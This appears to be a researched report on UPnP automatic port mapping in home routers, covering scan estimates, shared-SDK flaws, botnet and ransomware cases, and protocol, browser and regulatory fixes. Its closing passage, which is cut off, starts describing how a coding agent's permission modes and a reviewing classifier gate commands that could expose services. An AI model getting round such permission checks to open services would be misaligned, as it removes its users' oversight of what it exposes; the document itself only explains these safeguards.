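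In June 2020 the Turkish researcher Yunus Çadırcı announced CallStranger, a flaw in how UPnP devices send updates to subscribers. A subscriber tells the device where to send updates, and an attacker could name any address, including one outside the network. The flaw affected televisions and printers as well as routers, and it did not involve port mapping. Dark Reading's *Vulnerability in Plug and Play Protocol Puts Billions of Devices at Risk* (2020) reported that attackers could reach nearly 5.5 million "vulnerable devices" over the internet, and attributed the count to the CERT Coordination Center. Help Net Security's *UPnP vulnerability lets attackers steal data, scan internal networks* gave the same number but traced it to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, and described it as the number of internet-facing devices with UPnP turned on. The second description is more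 accurate, because a Shodan search of this kind does not test each device for the flaw. The "billions" in Dark Reading's headline were devices on local networks, and HotHardware's *Millions Of Connected Devices Vulnerable To CallStranger UPnP Network Security Flaw* pointed out that far fewer were open to attack from the internet.

Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet and alerts network owners to problems, looks for open UPnP discovery services every day (*Open SSDP Report*, 2022). Its figure from August 2026 counts infected devices rather than open UPnP services. An article listed on its *Media Coverage* page reports that Shadowserver had identified about 296,000 devices, including routers, gateways and cameras, infected by Dysphoria, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under attackers' control). *4 Тбит/с через домашний Wi-Fi*, a Russian news report (Antipov,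 2026), says that Dysphoria's developers had programmed it to forward ports automatically through UPnP.

If Dysphoria does this from an infected camera behind a sound router, the router creates the mapping as designed. But the 296,000 figure covers all infected devices, including any that never requested a mapping. It is close to Seaman's count of 277,000 routers with open mapping controls only by coincidence, since the two figures count different things.

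### Why the totals form no simple trend

| Source and date | Devices that answered | Control service reachable | Suspicious mappings found on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 2012 | 81 million addresses over five and a half months | About 17 million, estimated from a sample | Not measured |
| Akamai, published 2018 | 4.8 million | 765,000 | 65,000 devices (relays to outside addresses) |
| Seaman, November 2018 | 3.5 million, described as "vulnerable" | 277,000 | 45,113 routers (Windows file sharing) |
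| NSFOCUS, October 2019 | 2.28 million | About 1.07 million, against 390,000 with port mapping | 63,000 devices (broad definition) |
| Help Net Security, 2020 | About 5.5 million, from Shodan | Not given | Not given |

UPnP exposure very probably shrank after 2012, but much of the change in the first column comes from how people counted. Moore's 81 million accumulated over months of weekly scans, while NSFOCUS scanned once. Replacing the 81 million with the rough ceiling of 28 million still leaves a large fall to Akamai's 4.8 million. The apparent rebound, in which exposure more than doubled between late 2019 and mid-2020, is harder to believe. Nobody reported millions of newly exposed devices, and a Shodan search and a dedicated scan may not pick up the same equipment.

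The control service figures are also hard to compare. Akamai's number fell from 765,000 to 277,000 in about six months, which is too fast for households to have replaced their routers. An internet provider can fix the fault for all its customers at once by changing their settings, so the fall may be real, but a stricter test would have produced the same result. NSFOCUS's later figure of 390,000 is not evidence that the problem grew again, because NSFOCUS used a different method. The best evidence of a trend is the decline NSFOCUS measured between two successive years, though a single country accounts for most of it.

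A reply to a scan does not always come from a real device. Shadowserver warns that someone can forge replies to its scans and that a device with several addresses may answer from one other than the address scanned. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) examined a large group of supposed devices that the scanning service Censys had reported as using mDNS, another protocol for finding devices on a local network. From four of the five places where the researchers tested, about 93% of all addresses in the affected blocks answered, including addresses that cannot belong to any individual device. Equipment somewhere along the route was generating the replies. The study does not show that this happened in the UPnP scans, but a count of replies alone would not have revealed it.

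Writers also use "vulnerable" for different conditions. In the Rapid7 blog post that accompanied his report, Moore estimated that 40 to 50 million addresses were open to at least one of three attacks. Akamai later summarised his work as the discovery of "80 million vulnerable devices", which counts every address that replied as an exploitable device. Seaman used the word for both the 3.5 million and the 277,000, sometimes in the same sentence. Shadowserver's *Dashboard overview* avoids the problem by keeping a separate category for devices that are merely reachable, with no assessment of their security.

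### Shared code and slow patching

More than 1,500 manufacturers could make the same mistake because most of them, instead of writing their own UPnP software, used a software development kit, a package of ready-made code. Moore recorded 93 million distinct combinations of address and UPnP software, and 73% came from four kits. The largest share, 23.7 million, came from a kit Intel released in 2001 and its open-source successor, the Portable SDK. MiniUPnP, another open-source program, accounted for 19.5 million. D-Link, TP-Link and others used a third kit, probably from Broadcom, and Moore could not identify the maker of the fourth.

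The choice of kit seems to have affected whether a product's control interface was open. NSFOCUS found that, for a given kit supplier, the control service was usually either reachable on most devices or unreachable on most. Similarly, in 2012 Moore could rarely reach the control service on devices with the unidentified fourth kit. NSFOCUS also found that many products still listed their manufacturer as "Linux UPnP IGD Project", the software's default text. A company that had not replaced this placeholder with its own name had probably not reviewed which connections the software would accept.

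The kits also spread programming errors. Moore found eight flaws in the part of the Portable SDK that reads search messages, and the worst let an attacker take over a device by sending it one packet. The attacker did not need an open control interface or a port mapping. Devices at about 23 million addresses ran a version with this flaw. According to Moore, nobody had registered a security flaw in this code before, although manufacturers had been building it into products for over a decade.

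Old versions stayed in use long after better ones were available. The most common version of the Portable SDK dated from 2006, and 5.6 million of the combinations Moore recorded still had Intel's original code. MiniUPnP's developer fixed a serious flaw in version 1.1, released in April 2008. Four years later, 69% of the MiniUPnP installations Moore detected had the version number 1.0 in their responses, although some may have been earlier test versions with the same number. Manufacturers had recently shipped some devices with outdated kits.

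The developers of the Portable SDK released a fixed version the day Moore published his report. For a household to benefit, the router's manufacturer had to adopt the new code and issue an update, and somebody then had to install it. Moore expected that, in most cases, manufacturers would never update models they had stopped selling. Updating the SDK also did not close the control service on routers whose settings left it open.

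Later attacks support Moore's pessimism about updates. Trend Micro's *UPnP-enabled Home Devices and Vulnerabilities* describes a flaw in a software development kit from the chip maker Realtek that became public in 2015. The Satori botnet exploited it, and in 2019 Trend Micro still found many devices with old UPnP software. In March 2026 researchers at Fortinet, another security company, discovered a botnet that spread through a 2021 flaw in DD-WRT, replacement software for home routers. ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用* (2026), which reprints their findings in Japanese, says the error is in the code that handles UPnP search messages. An overlong value in one field overflows the memory set aside for it. In 2012 Moore had found that the Portable SDK mishandled the same field.

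## Evidence from inside homes and from recorded attacks

Internet scans miss the mappings on routers whose control interfaces are closed to outsiders. Researchers have had to run software inside homes or work backwards from particular attacks to learn how commonly port mapping is used as designed and how much harm that use has done.

### How many home routers have UPnP on

During 2011, two free programs for troubleshooting internet connections, Netalyzr and HomeNet Profiler, also searched users' home networks for a UPnP router. In *Probe and Pray*, Di Cioccio, Teixeira and colleagues (2012) analysed the results from almost 128,000 homes. They report in their summary that a router answered in around 35% of homes, but pooling the three datasets they list gives about 28%. The share was 22% in the largest dataset, 47% in one with many German homes and 54% in a small one with many French homes.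 Internet providers choose the router for many of their customers, so a sample that leans towards one country may largely reflect the settings of a few providers.

These shares are minimums, because some routers that did not answer may have had UPnP switched on. A firewall on the user's computer could have blocked the search or the reply.

Later samples gave higher figures. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used data from Avast, an antivirus company whose software can scan a home network for weak devices. The December 2018 data covered 15.5 million homes, and 63.4% of the routers supported UPnP. Every home had a Windows computer with Avast installed and a user who had chosen to start a scan. Of these homes, 27% were in Eastern Europe and only 8% in North America. Avast warns users about the problems it finds, so these homes may have been somewhat safer than average.

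A month later, Trend Micro found that UPnP was on in 76% of 46,614 routers belonging to users of its own free scanner. Most routers in both samples had UPnP on, but the 13-point gap between samples taken so close together suggests how much the result depends on who runs the scanner.

In *Open by Default*, Picón López (2024) examined the factory settings in router software from internet providers, mostly for European models made by Technicolor. UPnP was on in 91% of cases, including 3% where "secure mode" was off. Secure mode normally stops a device from requesting mappings for other devices. Picón López also surveyed people on social media about their routers, and 24% of respondents said UPnP had been on by default, 43% said it had not and 33% did not know. The paper does not give the number of respondents, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as 21.

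Retail routers may differ from those that providers supply. For *Exposed by Default*, Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2024) bought 40 routers from online shops in the United States and China, and classed UPnP port mapping as a feature that owners usually have to switch on. Owners tend to keep the factory setting, whatever it is. In Picón López's survey, 90% had left UPnP at its default. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, an online survey of 392 people, estimated that 91% of participants' routers ran on default settings.

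### Which devices request mappings

A router with UPnP on will probably grant a mapping, but that doesn't mean anything in the house has requested one. Trend Micro also published the share of each type of device with UPnP on: 27% of media players, 19% of games consoles, 17% of PCs, 11% of network storage devices, 9% of cameras and 5% of smart TVs. These figures don't show which devices request mappings, because a scanner of this kind finds devices that answer UPnP searches. A console can request a port by sending commands to the router without answering searches, and a media player that does answer them may only be offering films to the television.

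*Trying broadband characterization at home* has the same problem. It used UPnP measurements from over 13,000 users and found that homes with more UPnP devices were more likely to have a UPnP router, but those devices may never have used the router's port mapping service.

*Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one requester, libp2p, which is networking software used by the file-sharing network IPFS and the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A program built on libp2p automatically tries to create a port mapping through UPnP or a similar protocol. These mappings are self-provisioned, although someone who installs a peer-to-peer program presumably wants it to accept connections.

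The researchers collected data from 212 volunteers' clients in December 2022. Other machines' attempts to connect directly to a client succeeded more often when it reported an active mapping, so the mappings worked as intended. Without a mapping, the workaround, in which both machines send outbound packets at the same time, succeeded in about 70% of cases where the earlier steps had worked. The volunteers came from the IPFS and libp2p communities and were probably more technical than most users.

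None of these studies counts the mappings in a typical home or follows them over time, so we don't know what share of mappings outlasts the programs that requested them. Trautwein and colleagues also report that mappings can vanish without notice and that routers may misreport whether a mapping exists. libp2p therefore treats a router's confirmation only as a hint and has other machines test whether they can connect.

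### Homes with UPnP on and off

Picón López came closest to measuring the effect of port mapping when it works as designed. He works for CUJO AI, a network security company, and used its anonymised records of security events in home networks to compare six groups of households over one week. In the two groups where UPnP was on by default, more than half of households had at least one incoming remote access event, compared with 10% or fewer in each of the four groups where it was off by default.

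The difference is large enough to take seriously, and it fits how UPnP works. But the households differed in more than their UPnP setting. For example, some providers run an additional layer of NAT, which UPnP cannot open. With only six groups, one or two such differences could account for much of the gap.

The paper also does not separate hostile remote access events from welcome ones, and a person checking a camera from work could plausibly produce such an event. Picón López concludes that automatic port forwarding is a significant factor in the spread of botnets, but he does not give the infection rates for the two kinds of household that he would need to support this. He matches peaks in botnet activity to attacks by KillNet, a group that floods websites with traffic, but does not divide the infected devices by UPnP setting. His figures are good evidence that a default changes how many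 homes outsiders reach, but they do not show how many of those homes were harmed.

### Malware on a home computer

Recorded attacks provide the missing detail about harm in individual cases. In the simplest attacks, malware already running on a PC requests the port mapping.

Conficker was a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Once on a computer, and without the owner's knowledge, it started a small web server and used UPnP to have the router forward a port to it. The next computer it attacked downloaded a copy of the worm from that server. The mapping exposed the worm's server, not the owner's files, and the worm had already harmed that household through the Windows flaw. The mapping mainly harmed other people, because it let a computer behind a home router pass on the infection.

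Pinkslipbot, also known as Qakbot or Qbot, steals banking details. The security company McAfee reported in June 2017 that its operators were using infected home computers as relays between other victims and the real control servers. A relay has to accept inbound connections, so the malware used UPnP to create port mappings. McAfee warned that these mappings could remain after antivirus software had removed the malware, and it released a tool to find and delete them. Hemel had warned about leftover mappings in 2006.

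Without UPnP, Conficker would have spread less easily from homes and Pinkslipbot's operators would have had fewer relays, but in both cases the malware was already on the computer before it requested a port mapping.

Lists of UPnP attacks often don't distinguish how a device became reachable from how the attacker got in. *An Overview of UPnP-based IoT Security* (Kayas, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) names Qbot and Mirai as examples of what unsecured UPnP can lead to. Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, got into devices such as cameras and video recorders by trying lists of factory passwords, though UPnP may have made some of those devices reachable.

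### Internet cameras

Some port requests come from products that the owner bought and wanted, such as cameras. runZero, a company that makes network scanning software, wrote that the internet cameras botnets commonly target became reachable "almost certainly via UPnP". That is plausible, since many cameras request ports, but it is an inference, because a port forwarded by hand looks the same from outside. Some devices can be reached without a port mapping, because IPv6, the newer addressing system, lets every device have its own public address. Ye and colleagues found that five of the 25 routers on which IPv6 worked had no default firewall to block incoming connections.

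Persirai is the best-known case in which a camera's own UPnP requests played a part. Trend Micro announced this botnet in May 2017 and said that it attacked more than 1,000 camera models based on one Chinese manufacturer's product. A Shodan search found about 120,000 vulnerable cameras on the internet, but this figure does not show how many were infected or had UPnP mappings.

The cameras could use UPnP to open a port on the router, which made their settings page reachable from the internet. Trend Micro thought that many owners did not know their cameras were exposed. Persirai's operators took control through published software flaws, and a strong password did not stop them. Closing the port would have made the cameras much harder to attack, but owners who did not know about the exposure had no reason to close it. *Open port 1900*, a guidance page from the UK's Government Digital Service,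 also gives cameras and printers as examples of devices that can be reachable from the internet without anyone intending it.

Factory passwords have become less of a problem since Mirai. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a review of the documentation for 170 consumer devices, which found that only 4.7% came with a default password. The one internet camera tested for the paper, a Tapo C210, had no default password, and its local account stayed off until the owner created one. A camera like this would resist Mirai's method even if its port were open, but these measures would not protect it against the kind of flaw that Persirai used.

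### Televisions and Chromecasts

In early 2019, strangers hijacked Chromecasts, small devices that play internet video on a television, to show a message urging viewers to support the YouTuber PewDiePie. They also reached Google Home speakers and smart TVs. Trend Micro attributes the hijacking to poorly configured routers with UPnP enabled, which had forwarded public ports to these devices. Google also blamed router settings.

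Open ports contributed more to this attack than to any of the others. A Chromecast accepted commands from the local network without a password because its designers assumed that anyone who could reach it was in the house. Once a router had forwarded the right port, strangers could send it commands without stealing a password or exploiting a programming error. Owners learned of the exposure when the message appeared, and the harm was an unwanted video.

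Trend Micro does not say whether the Chromecasts or another program in the home requested the ports. An outsider could also have added them through an open control interface, as in the UPnProxy campaigns, in which case this would not be an example of port mapping working as designed.

In a similar case, Picón López identifies the devices making the requests as certain LG televisions. When installed, they repeatedly asked the router to forward ports 3000 and 3001. Those ports served a phone remote-control app meant for use inside the home, so it is hard to see what the owner gained from opening them to the internet. The televisions also had four software flaws. One let an outsider register as a user without permission, and the others could then give that user full control of the set.

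A Shodan search found more than 90,000 LG televisions potentially open to attack. Picón López reports no attacks on them, so this is evidence of exposure, not harm. It also shows how little deliberation a port mapping can involve. The manufacturer chose to request ports for a local feature, and the router granted them because it granted every request by default.

### Network storage and ransomware

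The most costly cases involve network storage devices, which hold a household's or small office's files and often its backups. QNAP, a Taiwanese manufacturer, gave its devices an option to set up port forwarding through UPnP so that owners could reach their files from elsewhere. In January 2022, criminals began using ransomware called DeadBolt to encrypt the files on QNAP devices exposed to the internet, and demanded bitcoin for the key. QNAP advised customers with exposed devices to turn off port forwarding on the router and UPnP forwarding on the storage device.

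The attackers again used an open port to reach the devices and exploit a programming error, in this case a flaw in QNAP's software. The result was far worse than with the Chromecasts because the QNAP devices stored photographs and business records, which people lost.

Owners must have varied in how much they knew. Some had turned on remote access deliberately and would have known that the device was on the internet, even if they had never seen the port number. Others had forwarded the port by hand, without UPnP. QNAP's advice covered both kinds of forwarding, so it doesn't show what share of the victims were exposed through UPnP, but it is good evidence that the company regarded exposure as the most urgent thing to fix.

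### The mappings that did no harm

Two studies give a rough idea of how many homes have infected devices, but neither separates homes by UPnP setting. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that checked visitors' home networks from outside. Between February 2022 and May 2024, 114,747 people used it, nearly all in Japan. The researchers found vulnerable devices for 417 of them (0.36%) and signs of infection for 171 (0.15%). The users chose to visit, so they may not be representative, and the scan could miss vulnerable devices if it did not recognise the model.

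Infected devices often probe internet addresses to find other devices to infect, so Kumar and colleagues monitored about 4.7 million addresses for one day to see where probes came from. Of the 500,716 homes that Avast users scanned that day, 1,865 (0.37%) were sending such probes.

That figure allows a rough upper limit. Suppose that every one of those homes had UPnP on and was infected through a port mapping. If 63% of all the homes had UPnP on, fewer than 6 in every 1,000 homes with it on would have been probing. The real share due to mappings must be lower, since malware also arrives by email and through infected downloads. But the limit covers only one day and one kind of behaviour. A storage device encrypted by an attacker, a hijacked television or a camera that a stranger was watching might send no probes.

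Kumar and colleagues had data from inside the homes but could not determine how particular homes had become infected. They found that 51.2% of routers with a service reachable from the internet had a known vulnerability or a weak password, compared with 25.8% of other routers, so exposed equipment should not be treated as a random sample of what people own.

Case reports can't fill this gap, because investigators start with an infected camera or an encrypted storage device and work back to the open port. They don't write reports about devices that caused no trouble, such as a console that has held a port open for ten years without incident. The cases show that mapping as designed has contributed to harm, usually in combination with a software flaw, but we can't use them to work out whether this happened to one mapping in a hundred or one in a million. To measure the rate, a researcher would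 need the mapping tables of ordinary routers, including those in homes where nothing went wrong, and a record of which devices attackers later took over. Internet providers that manage their customers' routers are well placed to collect both.

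## Attempts to fix automatic port mapping, and their adoption

By November 2003, two years after approving the first gateway standard, the UPnP Forum had a way for a router to check who was asking it to open a port. Almost no manufacturers used it. Later fixes required less from manufacturers and households, and a few reached ordinary homes, although the evidence on adoption is limited for nearly all of them.

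### Device Security and DeviceProtection

The 2003 scheme was called Device Security. *DeviceSecurity:0.93 Service Template* (Ellison, 2003) described it in draft form for outside review, and the UPnP Forum approved the finished version on 15 November.

Each device has its own password of about six characters, which the manufacturer usually prints on a label or card. The owner types it into a program called a Security Console. The device then records that console as its owner and ignores later attempts to claim it the same way. The owner uses the console to decide which other devices and programs may send which commands. An approved program agrees on secret keys with the device and signs each command with them. It also numbers its commands, so an eavesdropper can't replay a recorded one.

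Requiring signatures on a router would have stopped the Flash attack, since a malicious web page has no key to sign with. It would also have stopped a new camera from opening its port until someone had found the router's label, run the Security Console and approved the camera. A router that required signatures would have refused every existing game and messaging program too, so the first manufacturer to adopt the scheme would probably have received the support calls that UPnP was supposed to prevent.

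The Forum later conceded that "support and deployment of this standard has been extremely limited", as quoted in CERT/CC's *Router devices do not implement sufficient UPnP authentication and security* (2015), vulnerability note VU#361684. The reasons were a cumbersome user experience and the industry's lack of interest in advanced features such as public-key infrastructure, a system of certificates that prove identity.

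The UPnP Forum tried again with DeviceProtection, which it adopted on 24 February 2011. This service assigns roles to requesters. A requester that has not proved its identity has the Public role. One that somebody has introduced to the router should automatically receive the Basic role. The Admin role covers changes that affect the whole network. Iyer and colleagues recommended that gateways include DeviceProtection but did not require it.

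Moore wrote in 2013 that manufacturers rarely implemented authentication. In August 2015 CERT/CC was still urging them to adopt DeviceProtection, and said it was unclear how widely UPnP's security standards were used. Its note lists 24 vendors, 22 of them with unknown status. The Forum documented that Device Security failed, but DeviceProtection's failure is an inference, because nobody seems to have counted the routers that use it.

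### The second gateway standard

The second gateway standard, which the Forum adopted in September 2010, also limited what requesters could do without proving their identity. Its part on port mappings, *WANIPConnection:2 Service* (Stark, Schmitz and colleagues, 2010), requires some limits and only recommends others.

A compliant gateway must reject UPnP requests from the internet, so it cannot leave its control interface open to them. It must limit each lease to one week (604,800 seconds). If a program requests a permanent mapping by setting the lease to 0, the gateway grants a week instead. Only methods other than UPnP, such as the router's settings page, can create a permanent mapping. The gateway must also be able to restrict a mapping to one outside address, so a camera could request a mapping that accepts connections only from its owner's office.

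The one-week limit closes abandoned mappings. It would have closed the ports that Pinkslipbot left open after antivirus software removed the malware, and the port of a camera that its owner had thrown away. But a camera that is still plugged in can keep its port open for years by renewing the lease.

The rules on who may request what are recommendations. Iyer and colleagues set them out by role:

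| Mapping requested | Ports 1024 and above | Ports below 1024 |
|---|---|---|
| To the requester's own address | Public (no authentication) | Basic |
| To another device | Basic | Admin |

Stark and colleagues applied the port limit to the internal port as well as the external one. A camera with its web server on port 80 would therefore have to authenticate, as would a program trying to expose Windows file sharing on port 445. But a port's number is a poor guide to whether exposing it is safe. The camera's manufacturer could avoid the rule by moving the web server to port 8080, and the LG televisions' requests for ports 3000 and 3001 would have passed unchanged.

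Manufacturers did not have to follow even these rules. Iyer and colleagues wrote in one place that a gateway had to support the standard's security policy and could use a stricter one. In another, they allowed manufacturers to choose a different policy, such as a looser one that let programs open ports below 1024 without authentication.

Much of this leniency came from the need to keep old programs working, such as a game from 2005 that could not authenticate itself to a router. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — UPnP Device Architecture* (2017), which republished the standard, lists among its aims that the first version's basic functions should work without new protocols.

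When the UPnP Forum deprecated the first version in March 2015, it made the second a condition of its UPnP+ certification. It is hard to tell how many home routers follow the second version, partly because the version a router announces may not be the one it follows. MiniUPnPd, the MiniUPnP project's router software, has an option that makes a second-version gateway announce itself as a first-version one, according to the sample settings in DragonFly BSD's code collection. First-version mode is on by default in *upnpd*, a settings page for the free router operating system OpenWrt. A count of announcements could therefore understate adoption, and there is no published count of routers that enforce the one-week limit.

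### NAT-PMP and the Port Control Protocol

Apple's rival protocol, NAT-PMP, has existed since about 2005. Cheshire and Krochmal (2013) published its specification, *NAT Port Mapping Protocol (NAT-PMP)*, as RFC 6886 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A NAT-PMP request has no field for an internal address. The router uses the address the request came from, so a laptop can open a port only to itself. Mappings also expire, and a program that still needs the port has to renew the mapping before then. The specification recommends a lifetime of two hours.

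NAT-PMP does not check who sent a request, so malware can still open a port to the computer it has infected. The protocol also relies on the router ignoring requests from the internet. Rapid7's *R7-2014-17* (2014) reported that about 1.2 million devices answered NAT-PMP messages from the internet, which the specification forbids.

If a router that accepts such requests receives one from an attacker on the internet, the rule about addresses makes it forward traffic to the attacker's address. Rapid7 estimated that attackers could intercept incoming internet traffic on about 1.03 million of the devices. Reaching a computer inside the home was harder than with an open UPnP control interface, because the attacker had to forge a local source address and many networks block such forgeries.

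Rapid7 inferred these figures from the devices' replies and tried the attacks only in its laboratory. It obtained some of the products it suspected but could not find a situation in which they were vulnerable. It said the number of devices open to the worst attacks was unknown. About 7,400 replies came from one Israeli provider whose equipment answers any unexpected message of this type. Rapid7 blamed most cases on misconfigured copies of MiniUPnP, and wondered whether some people had plugged their routers in backwards. By October 2014 the MiniUPnP developers had changed their program to discard NAT-PMP requests from the internet side. They also required anyone installing it to edit the configuration file first.

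*Port Control Protocol (PCP)* (Wing, Cheshire and colleagues, 2013), published as RFC 6887, defines the IETF's successor to NAT-PMP. PCP covers simple firewalls and IPv6 as well as NAT. As in NAT-PMP, a mapping normally goes to the requester's own address. A device can request a mapping for another device, but an early IETF draft required security measures to ensure that the requester had the authority to do so. *Port Control Protocol (PCP) Authentication Mechanism* (Cullen, Hartman and colleagues, 2015) later added a way for requesters to prove that authority on networks that need it.

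PCP can also control a provider's equipment. IETF's *Internet Gateway Device*, published as RFC 6970, describes a translator inside the home router. When a games console sends an ordinary UPnP request, the router converts it to PCP and passes it to the provider. This would let UPnP work behind a provider's additional layer of NAT, where it otherwise fails. However, an unauthenticated request from a device in the home could also reach the provider's network, unless the home router checked it first.

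Evidence on uptake is sparse. According to an OpenWrt guide marked as partly out of date, NAT-PMP was never widely adopted. Some programs, including the file-sharing program Transmission, can use either UPnP or the newer protocols. Routers can also offer both, and OpenWrt's default settings enable UPnP and NAT-PMP together once the owner starts the service. If UPnP is still lax on such a router, NAT-PMP's stricter rule adds little protection, because a malicious program can use UPnP instead.

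### Secure mode and access lists

Secure mode in MiniUPnPd closes that gap by applying NAT-PMP's rule to UPnP. MiniUPnPd also has an access list, in which each line allows or denies a range of external ports, a range of home addresses and a range of internal ports.

On OpenWrt, the service is off until the owner turns it on. Secure mode is on by default, and the preset access list allows ports from 1024 up and denies the rest. The router maker Teltonika Networks made similar choices. Its *RUT951 UPNP* lists secure mode as on by default, and its *RUTM10 UPNP* describes two preset rules, one that allows high ports and one that denies everything else. These defaults come close to the second gateway standard's recommendations and require no passwords, labels or changes to old programs.

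Secure mode also has the best evidence of adoption among the fixes to the protocol. Picón López examined provider-supplied router software and found that about 29 in 30 of the configurations with UPnP on also had secure mode on. The sample was mostly European, and the share could be quite different elsewhere.

Secure mode blocks the attack Hemel demonstrated, in which one computer exposed another. The attacks through the browser would still work, but they could expose only the computer that had visited the malicious page. Secure mode does not prevent most of the recorded harm from mappings that worked as designed, because it lets a device open ports to itself. Computers infected with Conficker, the cameras that Persirai attacked and QNAP's storage devices all did this.

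### Advice to switch UPnP off, and default settings

In 2013, Moore advised switching UPnP off on internet-facing equipment. Moore also recommended replacing any equipment on which UPnP couldn't be switched off, Lemos reported in *Plug-and-Play Flaws Leave Millions of Devices Vulnerable*. CERT/CC gave milder advice two years later, suggesting that people consider disabling UPnP and that those who needed it weigh the risks and rewards.

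Most owners did not follow the advice to turn UPnP off. In January 2019 Trend Micro found it on in 76% of the routers it examined, so at most 24% of the owners could have turned it off. The actual share was probably much lower, because some routers ship with UPnP off. Everyone in the sample had installed a security scanner, so they were presumably more concerned about security than most people.

The advice to turn UPnP off may not have helped everyone who followed it. OpenWrt recommends leaving UPnP off and forwarding ports by hand where practical. But Picón López points out that ports opened by hand often stay open indefinitely, while a program using UPnP can close its port when it finishes. A Switch owner who turned UPnP off and followed Nintendo's instructions would have nearly every port forwarded permanently. Turning UPnP off clearly reduces exposure only in homes where nothing needs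 an inbound connection or where the owner forwards only a few ports.

A default setting also affects people who never see such advice. Picón López had found far more incoming remote access in the groups of households where UPnP was on by default, and he argued that every router should ship with it off. He also proposed a plain warning beside the UPnP setting, because the settings pages he examined from D-Link and Netgear explained little about the danger. His comparison supports his argument about defaults, though the groups also differed in other ways. It does not show how many providers have changed their defaults, or when.

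### Relays, hole punching and IPv6

Some products no longer need an inbound connection, so the router needs no port mapping. A camera, for example, can keep an outbound connection open to its manufacturer's server, which is in effect a tunnel. When the owner opens the phone app, the app connects to the same server, which relays the video. Picón López recommends this arrangement partly because the company running the server can watch for suspicious connections, but he acknowledges that it creates dependence on that company and could reduce privacy.

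Hole punching is a workaround in which both machines send outbound packets at once, so no server has to carry the video. If it fails, the program can use a relay.

When a device uses a relay instead of an open port, its protection depends on the checks the relay makes. In 2019 the security researcher Paul Marrapese disclosed flaws in iLnkP2P, connection software used in more than two million cameras and other devices. Attackers could guess the devices' identification numbers and connect to cameras behind routers, even without a port mapping. A scan of a home's public address would not have revealed the flaws.

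Relays and hole punching probably prevented many port mappings, since a product that works without a mapping has less reason to request one. But no one has published a count of the products that stopped requesting ports. Some programs, including those built on libp2p, use these techniques and still try to create a mapping.

IPv6 also removes the need for port mapping, but a firewall then has to block the unwanted connections that NAT used to discard. The second gateway standard is stricter for IPv6 than for IPv4. Iyer and colleagues recommended requiring authentication for every pinhole (an opening in the IPv6 firewall), even when a device requests one for itself on a high port. They also recommended that a router without DeviceProtection offer only the functions that need no authentication. If such a router followed both recommendations, no program could open an IPv6 pinhole through UPnP.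 The designers could be this strict because the pinhole service was new and no old programs depended on it. Ye and colleagues found that some routers had no such firewall, which may matter more in practice than who can open a pinhole.

### Permission prompts in browsers

In a 2015 note, CERT/CC described how a malicious web page could attack a router. It gave the problem a base severity score of 4.3 out of 10, compared with 9.4 for the open control interface in 2011. CERT/CC advised manufacturers to put random identifiers in their control addresses, but doubted that this would fully solve the problem. Some vendors said they already used random identifiers, but many had not adopted them.

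The alternative was to change the browser. Afek and colleagues found that Mike West had proposed such restrictions in 2017 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. They objected that his version did not always stop requests sent to a name instead of a numerical address, so an attacker could still get around it by changing where a name points. Google later developed a scheme for the browser to ask the local device for permission, much as Afek and colleagues had suggested. This required changes to devices that rarely receive updates, and Google put the scheme on hold.

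Since version 142, released in October 2025, Chrome has asked the user for permission when a public website tries to contact a device on the local network. Chrome normally updates itself, so this change reached most of its users far faster than new router software would have. Of all the fixes, it comes closest to asking a person to approve a port mapping when it is requested. But the prompt asks whether a site may contact local devices, not whether it may open port 8080 to the internet, and someone who wants a website to find their printer may well agree. The prompt also has no effect on cameras, televisions or malware, which can contact the router without a browser.

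### Product-security rules

ETSI EN 303 645, a 2020 European standard for consumer devices, bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to accept reports of security flaws and to disable network interfaces that a product doesn't use. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 made a small part of this compulsory from 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessed default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long a product will receive security updates. A camera that meets all three requirements can still open its own port without telling the owner.

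The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring products to have a secure default configuration and a limited attack surface, including their external interfaces. It also places routers among the "important products" that face stricter rules on proving compliance. These design requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027, so as of late 2026 the Act does not require any manufacturer to change a default. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. It is also unsettled whether a router with UPnP on counts as secure by default, because the Act does not mention UPnP and leaves such details to technical standards and regulators.

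### Which changes probably reduced exposure

The fall in scan totals since 2012 is evidence that fewer routers leave their control interfaces open to the internet. Secure mode and browser prompts cannot explain the fall, since neither affects whether a router responds to requests from the internet. Better default settings in newer routers, changes by internet providers and the retirement of old equipment are more likely causes. The second standard's ban on such requests may have contributed, but the scans do not show which version of the standard a manufacturer was following when it closed the interface. Expiring leases may have removed some of the mappings that attackers added, as NSFOCUS guessed.

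Provider defaults have the strongest evidence of an effect on mappings requested from inside the home, because Picón López observed a large difference between groups of households. Relays and hole punching may have had an equal or larger effect, but that is an inference from how products work. The spread of secure mode is better documented than its benefit, since few recorded attacks depended on one device opening a port to another.

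Authentication would have given routers the most control over who opened ports, but there is no evidence that it reduced exposure. It required work from the household and cooperation from every program that requested a port. Secure mode and provider defaults required neither, although turning UPnP off by default meant some Xbox owners had to look for the setting to turn it on.

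## How AI agents can create services, accounts and permissions

A device on a home network opens a port through UPnP by sending AddPortMapping to the router, whereas an AI agent that can run commands has several ways to expose a service to the internet. If a developer asks a coding agent to show a colleague a draft website, the agent's ability to make the site public depends on its own software, which may stop a command before it runs, and on the company whose service the command uses.

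### What the agent's software allows

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, takes over the user's role of reviewing actions. Recent versions start in auto mode when a person opens a session in a terminal or the VS Code editor. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, Claude Code starts in Manual mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so it refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged approval beforehand.

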